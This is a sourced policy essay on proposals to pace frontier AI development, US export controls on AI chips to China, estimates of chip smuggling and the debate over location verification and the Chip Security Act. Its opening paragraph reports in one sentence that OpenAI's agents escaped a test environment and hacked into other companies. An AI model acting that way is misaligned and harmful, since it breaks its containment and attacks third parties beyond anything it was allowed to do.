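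The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were concerned about safety but made no threats. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They published the statement in July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 by early August.

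The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who know the technology are concerned, but not that staff forced their employers to do something the employers opposed. It is also impossible to work out what share of frontier researchers signed, because the companies do not publish how many they employ.

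The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and individual employees have a similar problem. Someone who refuses to work on a dangerous project can expect the employer to find a replacement or a competitor to go ahead. When Google's staff protested against Project Maven, the company withdrew, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. People who leave over safety may also add to the competition. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety, and Anthropic is now one of the largest users of AI compute. Their departure may have made the industry more careful, but it also gave OpenAI another serious rival.

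Researchers with scarce skills can demand stricter safety tests, but they can equally demand higher pay or more compute for a favourite project. Those paid partly in shares also lose money if their employer falls behind. Scarcity therefore helps safety most when many staff at several companies want the same precaution, because no one company can then hire replacements for those who refuse to work without it.

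A single well-informed whistleblower can alert a regulator. In June 2024, as The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked employers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

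California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on older and narrower laws.

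## Export controls and China's computing power

A government has much firmer legal authority over chips than over researchers, and since October 2022 the United States has used that authority to limit China's computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence to ship AI chips to China if they exceed a set performance limit. For the best chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses applications by default. The rules also cover many chips from foreign factories, because the United States claims authority over products that depend on American technology. It can therefore bar TSMC, in Taiwan, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei.

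The limit relies on a score called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100 has the same score as the H200, which differs mainly in its larger and faster memory. The main threshold is 4,800, slightly below the score of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Separate rules restrict sales of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Since December 2024, sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have also been restricted.

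### Changes in the rules since 2022

The first rule covered chips that matched the A100 in both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test, which brought those two chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to stay within the new limit.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to most of the world and to the weights of certain advanced closed models. It let close allies buy chips freely but capped most other countries at about 790 million TPP each through 2027. That is roughly 50,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the computing power in SpaceX's Colossus 1. After protests from industry and allied governments,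 the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration also changed course on sales to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders, and in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump in person and warned of a $5.5 billion loss. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

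The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips are shipped to China. Sending the chips through the United States let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

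Few H200s reached China in the months that followed. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was refusing most deliveries. In August Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

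Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, enough to buy about 89,000 H200s at a reported price of $27,000 each. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, disclosed that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips there (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

Two days later a new BIS rule took effect. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute from restricted American chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion framework. In early December 2026, the H200 was still eligible for a licence, newer chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell remained off limits, and the controls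 covered renting chips as well as buying them.

### Huawei's output

Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia turn mainly to Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The average Huawei chip counts as about 0.59 H100e and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power is

880,000 H100e ÷ 23,000,000 H100e ≈ 3.8 per cent.

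Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share reaches only 6 per cent. Memory is the tightest limit, as the expected sources for this year's chips show:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from an old stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
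| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 restrictions, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a nearly 200-fold lead in computing power. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's chips are also improving, and it expects the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9-fold, which would leave Nvidia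 about 100 times ahead.

Manufacturing is the other constraint. Huawei's chips come mainly from SMIC, a Chinese company that cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. This is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

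Defects are especially costly for large chips. In a simple model, the fraction of working chips is

Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>,

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there are 0.15 defects per square centimetre. (This figure is only an illustration.) A piece of silicon the size of those in the Ascend 910C, 6.65 square centimetres, would work 37 per cent of the time, while one of 4 square centimetres would work 55 per cent of the time. Huawei made this reduction in size for the Ascend 950, probably to get more working chips, and gave up performance as a result.

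McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's newer 950 chip has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C. This drop is some of the best evidence that the controls themselves hold Huawei back, because the 950 depends far more on Chinese factories. Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, which made millions of them for front companies before discovering that the customer was Huawei, and the chip's memory came from South Korea. McGuire favours the controls, but the specifications come from Huawei's own published plans.

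The forecasts still depend on guesses about how much memory Chinese factories will make and how much of it Huawei will get. They also use H100e, which ignores memory bandwidth. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. However, Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve less of their rated speed. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers but had to go back to Nvidia chips.

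### The small gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will drop when a stronger open model appears.

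The lag is longer on other tests. On a general index from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures includes the stronger models that American companies keep private. The figures also depend on which models companies choose to release. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

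A simple calculation shows why the small gap is surprising. McGuire puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at 4.2-fold a year. If compute alone determined a model's quality, a developer with 1/k of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level in

t = ln k ÷ ln 4.2 years.

A tenfold shortage would mean a lag of 1.6 years. A three-month lag would correspond to only a 1.4-fold shortage, and a lag of six and a half months to a 2.2-fold shortage.

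Part of the explanation is that a training run uses only a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A twentieth of those chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 100 days, would perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, comparable to the largest training runs of 2025. China can therefore carry out a few very large runs, but has less compute left for experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips for inference could explain this, but so could low prices.

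Followers can also learn from leaders by reading published research or through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit Chinese developers with using compute more efficiently. Some Chinese developers have probably used better chips than the law allows into China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad.

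How an American slowdown would affect China depends on the source of Chinese AI progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States. If American progress slowed, a Chinese developer that relied on distillation would have less to copy, while one with strong methods of its own could catch up.

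The controls may also take time to affect Chinese models. Huawei is still using stockpiled memory, and the restriction on foreign data centres is only weeks old. Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). If the gap is still about three months after a year or two of tighter restrictions, the case that compute controls slow Chinese AI will look much weaker.

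### Domestic chips and lost sales

Critics argue that the controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Developers who switch to Huawei find faults in its software and help fix them, which makes it easier for others to switch. Beijing has refused most H200 deliveries, which suggests that it accepts this reasoning and wants to protect demand for Chinese chips.

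The usual reply is that Huawei's sales are limited by supply rather than demand. McGuire notes that Huawei cannot make enough 910Cs to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia could sell many chips in China without taking orders away from it. This is convincing for the next few years but less so for the 2030s. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and the restrictions on foreign memory give it eager buyers. Even so, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's production in 2030 is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

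The controls also reduce American companies' sales. Technopolis News reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that November's rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that orders for newer chips would make up the difference. That is plausible while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. If supply catches up with demand, the loss of Chinese customers will reduce its revenue. Some buyers in South-East Asia may already prefer a supplier that sells chips without American conditions.

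### The dispute over the H200

The shortage of chips also gives opponents of H200 sales an argument about American buyers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The two chips use the same kind of HBM. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so

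100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000.

A B200 performs about 2.27 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, so American customers would lose about 170,000 H100e for China to gain 100,000.

This applies only to new production and assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, when few American customers were buying them, and IFP found only weak evidence that selling those would leave Americans short. The evidence is stronger for new chips. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from H200s to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which suggests that making one displaces the other.

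The loss to American buyers, however, would be only 0.7 per cent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, whereas China's gain would equal 11 per cent of Huawei's. For anyone who wants to preserve the American lead, China's gain is a bigger concern than delays at home.

McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. BIS later set a volume limit that IFP estimated would allow up to about one million. IFP also estimated that, with no chip exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a weaker version of Blackwell. Trump declined to allow B30A sales.

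Huang disagrees and argues that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States. Sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers working with Nvidia's software. Because Beijing resisted the H200, neither side has much evidence from its sales. Nvidia may have sold roughly 89,000 chips in its third quarter, about a tenth of Huawei's expected output for the year, which is too few to show whether large sales would slow Huawei or speed up Chinese AI.

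### Rented servers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the chips they could not import. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. The requirement also applies if the owner of the chips finds Chinese customers after importing them. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving them.

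Enforcement depends on what exporters know, because they need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use. A Chinese developer could try to avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary or by spreading its work over unconnected sites, each below the threshold. Spreading the work would make large training runs harder, but would be less of a problem for inference, which is easier to divide. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

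### Retaliation with gallium

China has responded with export controls of its own. In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rule, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced the restrictions on HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce but kept the licence requirement, so it can still restrict supply at short notice.

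Gallium suits this purpose because China produces nearly all of it and earns little from selling it. Banning gallium exports costs China far less than losing Chinese customers costs Nvidia. But a ban affects AI only indirectly, through the components around the processors. It also harms military electronics and other industries that have little to do with AI, so they bear some of the cost of US export controls meant to slow Chinese AI.

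Supporters of the controls can reply that China has more to lose from a wider conflict over chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. That estimate does not cover minerals, where China has the advantage. But Chinese gallium is probably easier to replace than ASML's most advanced machines, because refineries elsewhere could start producing gallium, while SMIC still has no substitute for the machines.

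## Estimating smuggled chips and checking where chips are

Export controls limit China's computing power only if the chips they cover stay out of China. Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into the country. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

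The amount is much harder to establish, because analysts can count known cases but have to guess how many remain undiscovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the median of 660,000 H100e, estimates it in two ways, one starting with chips that went missing outside China and the other with chips on sale inside it. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

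### Starting from known cases

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 from court documents and press investigations. The allegations involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power.

The larger figure, about 141,000 H100e, comes from a federal indictment that accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, but other passages suggest prosecutors think most of the chips got there. Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of them did.

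The other case, at about 111,000 H100e, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for, and the model allows for the possibility that none of them are in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed it was diverting chips.

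To get from the allegations to a total, one has to correct for false reports and for undetected smuggling:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that is true ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. (These two fractions are only illustrations.) The alleged total then falls from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, which leaves about 153,000. Its median detection rate is 25 per cent, so the total is

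153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 by this route. The simple version is close enough to show what happens when only the detection rate changes:

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

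Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for this route is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range in the table. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from one number that nobody has measured. Epoch AI gives a range for that number of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

The 25 per cent figure draws on estimates for other crimes, including tax evasion (25 per cent detected) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier sales. Very large schemes may also be easier to notice than small ones, so the known cases could be well over a quarter of the total. But investigations can stay secret for a long time. In the Supermicro case, American officials held up shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations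 public.

### Starting from sellers in China

Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly, and journalists have interviewed many of them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then scales up the result to include buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers.

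With values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for 2024, the calculation is

75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips.

Epoch AI's ranges are very wide, at 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the main evidence on volume is what sellers claim, and they have reasons to exaggerate their stock to customers and understate it to reporters.

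Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the known cases, and gets 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million).

The blend is closer to the sellers' figure, even though the known cases have more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail. For example, if two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, each has a median of 2, but their average has a median of 3.5 because a single 6 pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the errors in the two routes are unrelated. Here they are partly related, since five of the alleged cases appear in both routes and some of the others may involve the same chips. The interval's lower end, 290,000, is therefore less reliable than it looks.

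According to Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the country's total at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end of the interval and well over half at the high end. Both supporters and critics of the controls could cite that range.

### How much the estimates agree

Two other groups have published similar estimates. In 2023 CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank whose full name is the Center for a New American Security, could say only that smugglers might obtain anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Two years later it had enough press reports to settle on a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk took that figure as its starting point and added an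 estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 per cent higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of the extra difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each of which counts as about two and a half H100s.

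The agreement is less reassuring because the three groups did not work independently. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS. A single new case can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Supermicro indictment.

CNAS also tried a direct check, searching three Chinese online marketplaces and finding 132 listings for controlled chips. When sellers stated how many chips they had, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. Together, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and more than one seller may well have advertised the same chips.

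Trade records provide evidence of a different kind. The gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments came to $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponded to about 141,000 H100e. At the same price, the gap in the trade records would come to

3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e,

or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as different rules for recording goods that pass through a third country, and some of the servers may have contained chips that China could buy legally. But the figure covers only one country and only goods that somebody declared on arrival. It makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe, though it cannot distinguish between 300,000 and a million.

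### Measuring distance by the speed of a signal

The detection rate would be much less uncertain if regulators could check where chips are after a sale. A researcher at the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS currently has no reliable way to do this. It also can't afford many inspections. CNAS put the bureau's yearly enforcement budget at about $55 million, and smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million.

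The leading proposal is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies using a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and the message has to go there and back. The greatest possible distance is therefore

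d = 200 × t ÷ 2,

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

The result is a maximum distance, and the chip is usually much closer. Cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delays, which can make the chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but we may learn very little from a slow one. For example, Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds would rule out Hong Kong, but one in 40 milliseconds could come from either Hong Kong or a Singapore data centre with a poor connection.

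Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The accuracy is still about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. Sites near a border need a server close by. For example, a server next to a data centre 150 kilometres from China would need a reply from the chip in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is outside China.

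IAPS, a think tank, published an early design for ping checks in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors the timing method over satellite positioning because it is harder to falsify, although it is much less precise. IAPS also found that companies could introduce the timing method cheaply through software alone, whereas a method that needed new hardware would miss the millions of chips already in use.

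A ping check identifies the key inside a chip rather than the chip itself, so its result is only as trustworthy as the key is secure. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its behaviour instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

A chip that does not respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a secure facility with no internet connection. Investigators can treat a missing response as a reason to visit, but not as proof of a crime.

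Regular checks would still improve the estimates of smuggling. Suppose Nvidia sold a million chips to customers in South-East Asia and 950,000 of the chips replied fast enough to rule out China. If the keys were secure, no more than 50,000 could have been diverted there. Analysts could then replace a guess based on tax evasion with a measured upper limit. That limit would apply only to chips included in the checks, so the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would probably stay uncertain.

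### Comparing the methods

In 2026, CSET published a detailed comparison of physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail to an examiner, inventory software, and geolocation. The geolocation methods included satellite positioning, pings, and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the criteria, so an improved version of a rejected method could qualify later.

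The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings have the advantage because each inspection requires people to travel to a site, whereas the same few servers can check every connected chip repeatedly. If one of 100 foreign sites has diverted its chips and a regulator can afford five random visits a year, it has a 5 per cent chance of visiting that site in a given year.

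This consistency makes the ranking fairly convincing, provided the scenarios cover the ways pings could fail. The ranking doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how many smugglers they would deter. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections, which can establish what happened to a chip that stops responding.

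### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". The department would choose among them, so the bill permits ping checks without requiring them. The duty also applies only "to the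 maximum extent practicable", which gives the department a good deal of discretion.

The bill's best chance of passage is the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November, according to Rehman, the Chip Security Act was still part of the negotiations over the final text.

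On 3 December, the day Huang testified, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this a significant endorsement but does not list the bills. The Chip Security Act was therefore closer to passing, but it was not yet law.

### The dispute over tracking

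Chip companies have opposed the bill, arguing in part that tracking is impractical. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers that may pass through several layers of owners and operators.

Later evidence suggests otherwise. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking his bill required was technically doable. This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia already offers a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can verify where a customer's chips are, which supports his account. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November Nvidia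 announced it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 2 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. Because the requirement is only company policy, Nvidia could relax it if sales suffered, and other chip makers need not follow it. In his written testimony, Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. That is a reasonable argument for a legal requirement, though the testimony did not mention the bill.

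Another objection is that a tracking feature could be used to spy on customers or disable their chips. Nvidia's slogan against such features is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters reply that the bill requires none of these. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill requires no mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause limits what the government can demand, but it would not by itself stop a company from adding features the bill doesn't require.

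The privacy risk depends on how much information the system collects. A ping reveals a response time and a rough location, but nothing about the customer's data or models. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of the machines and checks their integrity. A cloud company could reasonably accept the ping but object to sending its supplier a continuous record of how its equipment is running. A law could reduce this concern by specifying what a location check may collect and who may see it.

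Foreign buyers may distrust American chips even if the safeguards are sound. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, an episode Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The accusation relied on unnamed American experts, and Beijing had its own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei. A tracking law would still make similar accusations easier to believe. In other countries, the reaction may depend on what customers get in return. The sales chief of one Nvidia partner in Malaysia worried about another layer of compliance but told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get their chips approved.

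Critics such as Tech Policy Press make a stronger point when they note that a chip's location does not identify its user. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about a million H100e of computing power through foreign data centres, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. Location checks can deal only with chips that have physically moved, so only rules on cloud customers, such as the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November, can deal with this remote use.

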